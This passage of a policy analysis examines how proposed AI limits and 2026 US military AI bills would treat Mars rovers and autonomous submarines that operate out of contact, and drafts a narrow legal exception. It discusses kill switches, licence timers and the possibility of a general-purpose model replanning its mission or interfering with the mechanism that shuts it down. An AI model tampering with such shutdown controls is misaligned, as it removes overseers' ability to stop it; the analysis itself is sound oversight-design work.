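| Proposal | Rover with AutoNav | Survey UUV | XLUUV that attacks pre-approved target types | XLUUV whose general-purpose model replans its mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps with a safety case | Allowed with a safety case, perhaps under stricter rules | Needs approval, a guaranteed limit on risk and a kill switch; banned above the caps |
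| Draft treaty (If Anyone Builds It) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if the model is new and took over 10²⁴ operations; otherwise probably allowed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Pause on development, then a charter; banned if superintelligent |
| *A Narrow Path* | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably only with a model from the international body |
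| Scientist AI only | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The rover's AutoNav is the simplest case. Engineers wrote its rules instead of training it on data, so it isn't AI under Aguirre's definition. The draft treaty's broader definition would include it, but AutoNav involves no training for the treaty to limit.

The limits would be a bigger problem for Claude, the model that planned two of Perseverance's drives in December 2025. Aguirre estimates that models of this kind took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations to train. The draft treaty would ban training a successor of that size, and the Sanders bill would pause work on one. Both proposals would therefore restrict the planning assistant, whose work engineers could check on Earth, but not the rover, which they couldn't steer in real time.

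The survey UUV navigates by itself and uses a trained classifier to recognise objects in sonar images. It is strong in autonomy and weak in generality. If the classifier matched a human expert, the vehicle would also be strong in intelligence, and Aguirre would require registration, a safety case and audits. Furgolle found that underwater recognition software lags behind similar software on land, which suggests that most such vehicles haven't reached that level.

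Adding a torpedo and a list of target types changes none of the three properties. The XLUUV still recognises sounds and follows a plan, and its classifier might be the same size as the survey vehicle's. Aguirre's general description of a tool is harder to satisfy, because he wants people to stay closely involved and make the key decisions, and choosing which ship to sink is surely a key decision. But a legislature could enact only his graded rules, and they would allow this submarine if its safety case passed.

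The XLUUV run by a general-purpose model is strong in all three properties if its model performs at expert level. It might abandon a survey to follow a ship, work out how to cope with a broken sensor and write itself new orders. Aguirre's rules would require the strictest approval for it, and would ban it if training its model took more than 10²⁷ operations.

### What the missing link changes

Suppose the navy connected this last submarine to the shore by a cable, so that an officer could watch and correct it at any moment. The draft treaty and the Sanders bill would treat it as they would without the cable, because their limits depend on the model's training and abilities. Aguirre would probably still rate it as strongly autonomous, since someone could easily cut the cable and let it carry on. A survey UUV that lost contact for a month instead of a day would keep the same classification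 under all three proposals.

The link does matter for the kill switch that Aguirre requires for systems with all three properties. A submarine in a distant strait may be out of range of a shutdown order for weeks. A navy could use a timer that shuts the submarine down unless it receives a new permission. Aguirre suggests something similar for data centres, where chips would stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licence.

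A data centre could renew its licence every few minutes, but a submarine that makes contact once a week needs a licence that lasts at least a week. If its software went wrong just after a renewal, the submarine could keep going for up to a week before the timer stopped it. The timer would work only if the general-purpose model could not interfere with the part of the system that obeys it. Longer gaps between contacts therefore make a dangerous system harder to approve, but they are not enough to make a system dangerous.

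### Weapons that pass the test

A weapon can satisfy a tool-only limit and still be a bad idea. Aguirre gives the example of a chainsaw, which is a tool but can still hurt people. CAPTOR, the torpedo-firing mine, would be allowed under every proposal in the table except the imagined law. It has little generality and needs no trained model, but it has engagement autonomy.

Rules on weapons apply a different test. The US Senate's draft defence bill of June 2026 would essentially ban lethal force by AI or autonomous systems "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That wording covers crude and clever systems alike. Whether it would stop the XLUUV with pre-approved target types depends on whether a commander's approval, given weeks earlier, counts as appropriate human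 judgment. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has used almost the same phrase since 2012 and hasn't banned such weapons.

Some lawmakers would rule out certain uses of AI no matter how good the software becomes. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office argues that militaries must keep some decisions under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". The bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons.

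By contrast, an unarmed research submarine run by a powerful general-purpose model would satisfy rules about lethal force but could still fall under a tool-only limit. A government worried about both killing by machines and loss of control over AI would need both kinds of rule, because it couldn't rely on the three-property test to keep an XLUUV from sinking the wrong ship.

### Could the sea push designers towards general AI?

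Submarines' software may not stay narrow. The sea is hard to see through, and submarines meet many problems that nobody planned for, such as a drifting net or a failing sensor that still gives plausible readings. Narrow software can fail badly in situations that its training didn't cover. Furgolle found that today's vehicles cope badly once their plan fails, and a general-purpose model is an obvious remedy.

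Aguirre notes that driving looks like a narrow task, but that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough to be safe. He also concedes that greatly improving one of the three properties tends to raise the others. A navy that only wants a better submarine could therefore make it more general.

But many underwater failures come from a lack of information, and a more general model would have the same sensors and orders that are just as old.

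A survey vehicle can also stop and surface, an option that a car in fast traffic often lacks. The survey vehicle's software therefore only has to notice that something is wrong. Noticing can be difficult, as the failing sensor shows, but it is easier than solving the problem.

Designers can also use general-purpose AI before the vehicle leaves. A model on shore could suggest thousands of things that might go wrong and a response to each. Engineers could test the responses in simulation and load the good ones into narrow software. Claude's part in the Mars drives was similar. This approach works less well for long missions in unfamiliar waters, and least well against an enemy who studies the software and tries to create situations it can't handle. A navy at war would therefore have the strongest reason to want a general model on board.

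Some designs would fall between narrow and general. Aguirre expects developers to use perhaps half of their limited computing power for general training and the other half for training on a small range of tasks. The resulting model would be superhuman at those tasks and have nearly human general ability to fall back on. A submarine with such a model might count as strong in two properties or in all three, and the navy would have a strong incentive to argue for two.

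Limits on training computation are clearer but may go out of date. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general-purpose models improved at the same rate, abilities that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 10²⁴ after two and a half years and fall below the draft treaty's limit. To try to prevent this, the treaty would restrict research into more efficient training and let the agency lower the limit.

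A navy could also make a submarine more general through software updates, without visibly changing the vehicle. A language model might at first only write the submarine's reports, and a later version might choose its search area. A regulator would have to reclassify the submarine after each update, which would mean inspecting software that navies keep secret.

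## Would these machines need an explicit exception, and how could one be written?

A Mars rover or an unarmed survey UUV would need no exception. Tool-only limits would already allow it, and the military AI bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 are mainly about weapons. An armed XLUUV that chooses its own targets while out of contact might pass a tool-only limit if its software is narrow, but some of the bills would stop it, and one includes a requirement that no submerged vehicle could meet.

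### Who must decide under the 2026 bills

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. Senator Adam Schiff followed on 8 June with the much longer *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. On the same day Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Three House members from both parties introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in July.

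| Bill | Who must decide, and when | Exempt | Waiver | Lost communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO Act | A designated commander controls the use of force and reviews any target outside the approved set before an attack | Unarmed platforms, mines, cyber tools, some defences against incoming weapons | None | The machine may not attack targets that no operator has selected |
| AI Guardrails Act | People exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment and supervision, at no stated time | No listed classes | Up to one year, renewable | Not mentioned |
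| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | People oversee or approve the decision to use the system lethally, and for five years verify every target | Missile defence and other defences against incoming weapons | None | Not mentioned |
| Coons–Reed bill | Personnel exercise judgment and monitor the weapon; officials review it before development and before use | Unarmed platforms, mines, supervised defences and, on conditions, weapons that nobody monitors continuously | For an updated legal review only | Not mentioned by name |

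*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill largely follows the Coons–Reed text. The draft would require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its attack. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The House version mostly directs the Pentagon to update its own directive on human judgment.

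The bills are often vague about when a person must decide, which matters a great deal for a vehicle that will be silent for weeks. The House bill on human authority would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use a system lethally. An admiral who sends an XLUUV to sea to sink warships has arguably approved that decision before the vehicle leaves the pier.

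The same bill has a second requirement that would be much harder to meet. For five years after the bill became law, a commander or operator would have to check any target against a source that wasn't generated by AI alone. Nobody could do that for a ship that an XLUUV found two weeks after its last message. Although the bill never mentions communications, for those five years it would probably rule out most attacks that a submarine might make on its own while out of contact.

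### The HALO Act's rule for lost contact

Only the HALO Act sets a rule for lost communications. An uncrewed weapon that loses contact, wholly or partly, must not select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The Act revives an idea from the pre-2023 version of the Pentagon's directive and applies it to fully autonomous weapons as well as semi-autonomous ones.

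The rule is ambiguous because it lists individual targets, specific target groups, and "general classes or specific types" of targets. Suppose a commander has approved attacks on one class of enemy frigate, and a frigate of that class passes. Nobody selected that particular ship, which suggests that the XLUUV must hold fire, but the commander did select its type, which suggests that the XLUUV may attack. The sponsors presumably added types to make the rule stricter, but a navy's lawyers could cite the addition to argue that the rule permits the attack.

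The definitions elsewhere in the bill are better. A "specific target group" can be a particular flotilla, but not a model of tank or aircraft. This removes the doubt over "groups" in the Pentagon's definition. Under the bill, an XLUUV with a list of target types would be an autonomous weapon, and officials would have to review it before development and again before use.

The bill also requires weapons that use AI to choose or attack targets to report their status to operators "in real time or near-real time". A submerged XLUUV on a silent patrol can't do that, even if its only target is a bridge that a human commander chose. The monitoring clause applies only "to the greatest extent possible", but the reporting clause has no such qualifier. Six months after the law took effect, the Pentagon would have to list the systems that failed the bill's requirements and stop using them. Lawmakers would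 need to write an exception for these vehicles or define "near-real time" more loosely.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law on its own. The Senate sent the Slotkin and Schiff bills to its Armed Services Committee, which based its draft mainly on the Coons–Reed bill instead. Axios, in *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, expected any limits on military AI to be included in the annual defence bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A vote to take up the Senate version had failed on 14 July.

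Congress had not finished the 2027 defense authorization bill by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House's version with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to add limits. Such delays are normal. Since the 1970s, Congress has on average finished this bill six weeks after the financial year begins in October.

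### Five seconds to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a different kind of rule in 2026. Congress would guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, if they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

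ARI derives its five-second figure from research on how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. People understand almost nothing in less than about three seconds, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. ARI calls five seconds a minimum and doesn't claim that it guarantees good judgment.

ARI's own example suggests that a five-second minimum is too low. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and the operator had less than ten seconds to react. ARI argues that an operator can't process and override the machine's recommendation in ten seconds or less, so manual control means little. By that reasoning, a five-second window would not have given the Patriot operator meaningful control.

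Whether a vehicle out of contact can comply depends on when the five seconds start. If they start only after an operator sees the target, the vehicle needs a communications link. With a ship listening ten kilometres away, the exchange would take about half a minute. An XLUUV that nobody can reach for a week could not, in that case, attack without a waiver.

A rule that only requires the weapon to wait five seconds before firing would achieve nothing. A ship at 15 knots would move 39 metres in that time, and no one would know the weapon had waited. The wait wouldn't help in deep space either, because a signal covers less than 3% of the shortest distance to Mars in five seconds.

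ARI's proposal covers only one part of the timing condition, how long the operator has to think, because ARI has in mind someone at a screen with too little time. A submarine commander may have had two weeks to think about the order, but he gave it before anyone had seen the ship.

A navy would therefore need a waiver for nearly every armed underwater patrol out of contact, and an official who signs the same form every month soon stops reading it. ARI calls lost communications the strongest case for autonomy, but points out that nobody can then step in when the machine is wrong.

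### Four ways to treat these machines

A legislature could leave the sea and space out of the law and rely on its definition of a forbidden system, which already excludes narrow machines such as survey UUVs. The best reason to do this is that courts may treat a list of exceptions as complete. If a law exempts Mars rovers by name, a judge may infer that the ban applies to similar machines the law doesn't name, such as a robot that explores collapsed tunnels. Leaving out exceptions also avoids creating a list that lobbyists could try to expand.

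Without an exception to ask for, a navy that wanted a powerful general-purpose model on its submarine would argue that the model counts as narrow. If it won, every company could use the same argument. Stretching the definition would be worse than stretching an exception, because it would free systems of every kind from the rules rather than only submarines.

Lawmakers could instead write the exception by function, exempting navigation, collision avoidance or fault handling on any machine. The HALO Act uses this approach when it exempts unarmed platforms. A functional exception fits the reason for having one, since these decisions often can't wait. It also treats a submarine and a tunnel robot alike.

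But a vehicle's function can change between voyages. Ghost Shark's payload can change, so an inspector at the pier learns only what is aboard that day. An unarmed vehicle can also find a target for someone else's missile. The HALO Act exempts systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify possible targets. The word "outcome" matters because identification is no longer the only outcome if a program's report goes straight to a launcher with no person in between.

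An exception by domain would exempt every machine under the sea or in space. It is the easiest to enforce, because it depends on where a machine is, which can be checked without inspecting its software. It also rests on physical limits on human control, so it wouldn't go out of date when AI improves.

However, whether a machine is underwater or in space is a poor guide to whether people can communicate with it. A cable-steered UUV has an excellent link, and radio signals reach a satellite in low orbit in a few milliseconds. An exception for space would exempt the interceptors planned for Golden Dome, even though a person might have a working link and a minute to decide. Companies have also proposed data centres in orbit, so under a tool-only limit with an exception for space, a company could put a forbidden general-purpose model there and use it from Earth.

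The last option is a waiver, by which an official sets the rule aside for one system or mission. The AI Guardrails Act has the strictest waiver in these proposals. The Secretary of Defense would have to sign it personally, and it would last up to a year. The Secretary would also have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver, and that the system is no more likely than trained operators to do something its commander didn't intend. The notice to Congress would have to state the area and period of use.

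Unlike a general exception, a waiver of this kind identifies who made the decision about a particular machine, and it expires. It also suits a case like the XLUUV, where the need for an exception depends on the waters, the orders and the state of the war.

The weakness of a waiver is that the official who signs it usually wants the machine. The Slotkin bill sets no limit on how often the Secretary may renew one. The bill's comparison with human operators would also be difficult to make under water. Submarine crews have sunk very few ships since 1945, so the human error rate would have to come from exercises. To show with 95% confidence that an XLUUV errs less than once in a hundred attacks, the navy would need about 300 realistic trials without a mistake.

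Other proposals are less strict. Representative Jill Tokuda's *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (2026) would require human approval to operate any weapon, but the Secretary could waive this by sending Congress a report on the scenario, the reason, the monitoring and the safeguards. The amendment sets no expiry date for waivers and gives Congress no power to object.

The timing of notice to Congress matters more for a submarine than for most weapons. Senator Gillibrand's office, in *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), describes a rule that would require 15 days' notice to Congress before the military deploys certain kinds of AI, or notice within 48 hours after deployment in extraordinary circumstances. A vehicle travelling at 5 knots would cover 240 nautical miles in those 48 hours. Tokuda's amendment gives no deadline in days. A clause recorded by AGORA, a database of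 AI laws and bills, would give the Secretary 30 days to report a waiver of the Pentagon's existing directive, so a 25-day voyage could be over before Congress knew of it.

The Coons–Reed bill combines a standing exception with something like a waiver. It would exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if the Secretary reviews it, finds it safer and more reliable than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision, and then notifies the defence committees of Congress, and if none of them objects within 30 days.

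This is the closest any of the bills comes to an exception for machines out of contact. But no continuously supervised uncrewed alternative exists for a long undersea patrol, because no communications link could support continuous supervision. Under a strict reading, the XLUUV could never qualify, while under a lenient one it would qualify at once because it has no competitor. Congress could resolve this ambiguity by specifying what the XLUUV should be compared with, such as a crewed submarine on the same patrol.

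The exception is also too broad. A weapon that qualifies is exempt from all the bill's requirements for oversight and review, including the duty to provide a way to switch off a system that misbehaves. An XLUUV may be unable to send live pictures, but it can still carry a receiver for an order to stop. An exception should remove only the requirement that the machine can't meet.

### How an exception widens

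Jamming can cut off contact with almost any machine. If a law lets a machine attack on its own whenever its link fails, the exception may begin with submarines, but in a war against a capable enemy it would soon cover aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. The enemy could trigger the exception by jamming the link, and might want to if it knew how to fool the software.

An operator can also trigger such an exception deliberately, as when a navy puts its XLUUV out of contact by ordering it not to raise an antenna. Lawmakers might try to exclude chosen silence, but every dive is partly a choice, and an inspector would find it hard to prove afterwards that a submarine could have surfaced safely. A simpler rule would ignore why contact was lost and give the machine no extra authority while it is silent.

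Qualifiers can also widen an exception. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require that operators be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could choose to leave out the receiver, then argue that intervention was not appropriate given the design.

The HALO Act and the Coons–Reed bill both exempt mines, but the HALO Act doesn't define "mine". CAPTOR, the torpedo-firing mine, would probably be exempt. An XLUUV that settles on the seabed and fires a torpedo at passing ships behaves in much the same way, except that it can move. A navy that wanted to avoid a review could be tempted to call it a mobile mine.

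The House bill on human authority exempts systems that engage "missiles, munitions, or other weapons" used against American forces. Its sponsors mainly have missile defence in mind, and as written the exemption would cover the Golden Dome interceptors. But an enemy's armed UUV is arguably a weapon too, so an XLUUV that hunts other XLUUVs might also qualify as a defence system. It could mistake an enemy's crewed submarine for an uncrewed one, because the two sound similar.

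A drafting slip can have the same effect. The HALO Act has an exception for when there is no time for a person to approve each interception and no death or serious injury is foreseeable. It applies to systems that defend against incoming munitions "or" to "unmanned aircraft systems". The sponsors probably meant defences against drones, but the literal wording covers the drones themselves.

Software updates can widen an exception after Congress has voted. The Coons–Reed bill treats a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system as approved. If each version resembles the one before it, the navy could eventually claim approval for a version that nobody would have approved at the start. The HALO Act handles this better because it would require a new review for a material change to the algorithms, mission, environment or intended targets.

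### A narrow clause

The best starting point is an exception by function that applies in any domain, with a stricter rule for force. A legislature could add the following clause to a law that requires people to be able to control a machine at any moment:

1. An uncrewed vehicle that is out of contact need not let a person watch, correct or stop it at any moment, provided it complies with the rest of this clause. Every other requirement of this Act still applies.
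2. While out of contact, the vehicle may navigate, avoid collisions, manage its energy and faults, take measurements and exchange messages. It may do nothing else without new instructions, except as paragraph 4 allows.
3. Before departure, a named official must approve the area the vehicle may enter, the date on which the approval ends and the times at which the vehicle must listen for messages. If the vehicle can't confirm that it is inside the area, if the approval ends, or if it misses two scheduled messages in a row, it must go to the safest state it can reach.
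4. The vehicle may use military force only against a fixed object or an individual vessel that a person selected in an order less than 24 hours old. Selecting a type or class of target is not enough.
5. Losing contact, for any reason, never adds to what a vehicle may do. A vehicle that can move under its own power is not a mine. A change of software or payload requires a new approval.

The time limits are adapted from the Hague rule on drifting mines. The limits in paragraph 3 resemble those in the HALO Act, which would require commanders to fix a period, an area and a set of targets in advance.

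### Testing it on an XLUUV

Suppose a navy sends an unarmed XLUUV on a 25-day survey. It may steer round a wreck, slow down to save its battery and abandon the trip if it springs a leak. It has to listen for messages once a day. Listening doesn't reveal it, though it may have to trail an antenna near the surface. Its position estimate drifts, so it must stay inside the edge of the approved area by at least the possible error, much as Perseverance enlarges its keep-out zones.

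Suppose the navy adds torpedoes and tells the vehicle to attack any enemy frigate in a strait. Paragraph 4 forbids this, because a class of ship is not an individual vessel. The vehicle could instead raise an antenna, send a description of the frigate and ask for an order to attack it. In the earlier example, the answer arrives in time if the ship passes straight overhead. The order would name that ship, so paragraph 4 would allow the attack. A ship that passes nine miles away would escape.

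An attack on a bridge is an easier case. An officer could select the bridge from shore and send the order when the vehicle is up to 120 nautical miles away, the distance it covers in a day at 5 knots. If a ceasefire began that evening, the order would lapse within 24 hours even if no message got through. The vehicle could still attack on an out-of-date order, but only for up to a day instead of weeks.

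Navies would object to paragraph 3, with some justification, because an enemy could send the fleet home by blocking its messages. The official could schedule messages less often on survey missions, where this would do little harm. On armed missions the fleet's authority to attack would already have expired after one day, so the navy would lose little more than time if the fleet went home.

A more serious objection is that the clause might push a navy towards cruder weapons, because it could lay moored mines to attack types of ship that an XLUUV may not. A mine is easier to chart and collect afterwards, but it may be worse at telling a frigate from a ferry. The clause can't solve this by itself, so lawmakers would have to apply the same 24-hour rule to mines, which navies have resisted for more than a century, or accept the difference because a mine stays where the navy put it.

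The clause wouldn't let the navy avoid a tool-only limit either. If the navy put a powerful general-purpose model in command, paragraph 1 would exempt the vehicle only from the requirement for continuous control, and any cap on training computation would still apply.

### Testing it on a Mars rover

Perseverance would easily qualify. AutoNav navigates, and AEGIS, the program that picks out interesting rocks, takes measurements. The keep-in zones planners draw could serve as the approved area. The official would have to set listening times to suit the mission and schedule none for the weeks when the Sun disturbs the radio link. Otherwise the rover would miss two messages and treat a predictable silence as an emergency.

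"The safest state it can reach" has to mean different things for different machines. A rover can stand still, and a submarine may surface or return to port. A lander five kilometres above Mars cannot stop or turn back, so its safest state is a completed landing, even if the wind has carried it out of the approved area. A lander could not obey a clause that simply told every vehicle to stop.

Paragraph 4 needs a definition of force that excludes NASA's DART probe, which deliberately hit an asteroid. The Kelly bill's definition is usable because it covers only military force against a target.

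The clause is too strict for more ambitious science. A rover that dropped its planned route to follow a discovery would break paragraph 2, because changing its tasks is not on the list. This hardly matters for Perseverance, since the team can choose the next rock within a day or so.

An explicit exception would matter for a probe in the ocean that scientists believe lies beneath the ice of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. A signal from Jupiter takes at least half an hour to reach Earth, and the probe would also need a way to send messages up through kilometres of ice. If it found something unexpected, it might have only hours before the current carried it away.

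Lawmakers could let unarmed vehicles change their scientific tasks without new instructions, but granting that freedom by waiver, one mission at a time, would be safer. Under a general exception, a navy could call an intelligence patrol an ocean survey, since the two use many of the same sensors. Europa missions are rare enough that an official could read every application.
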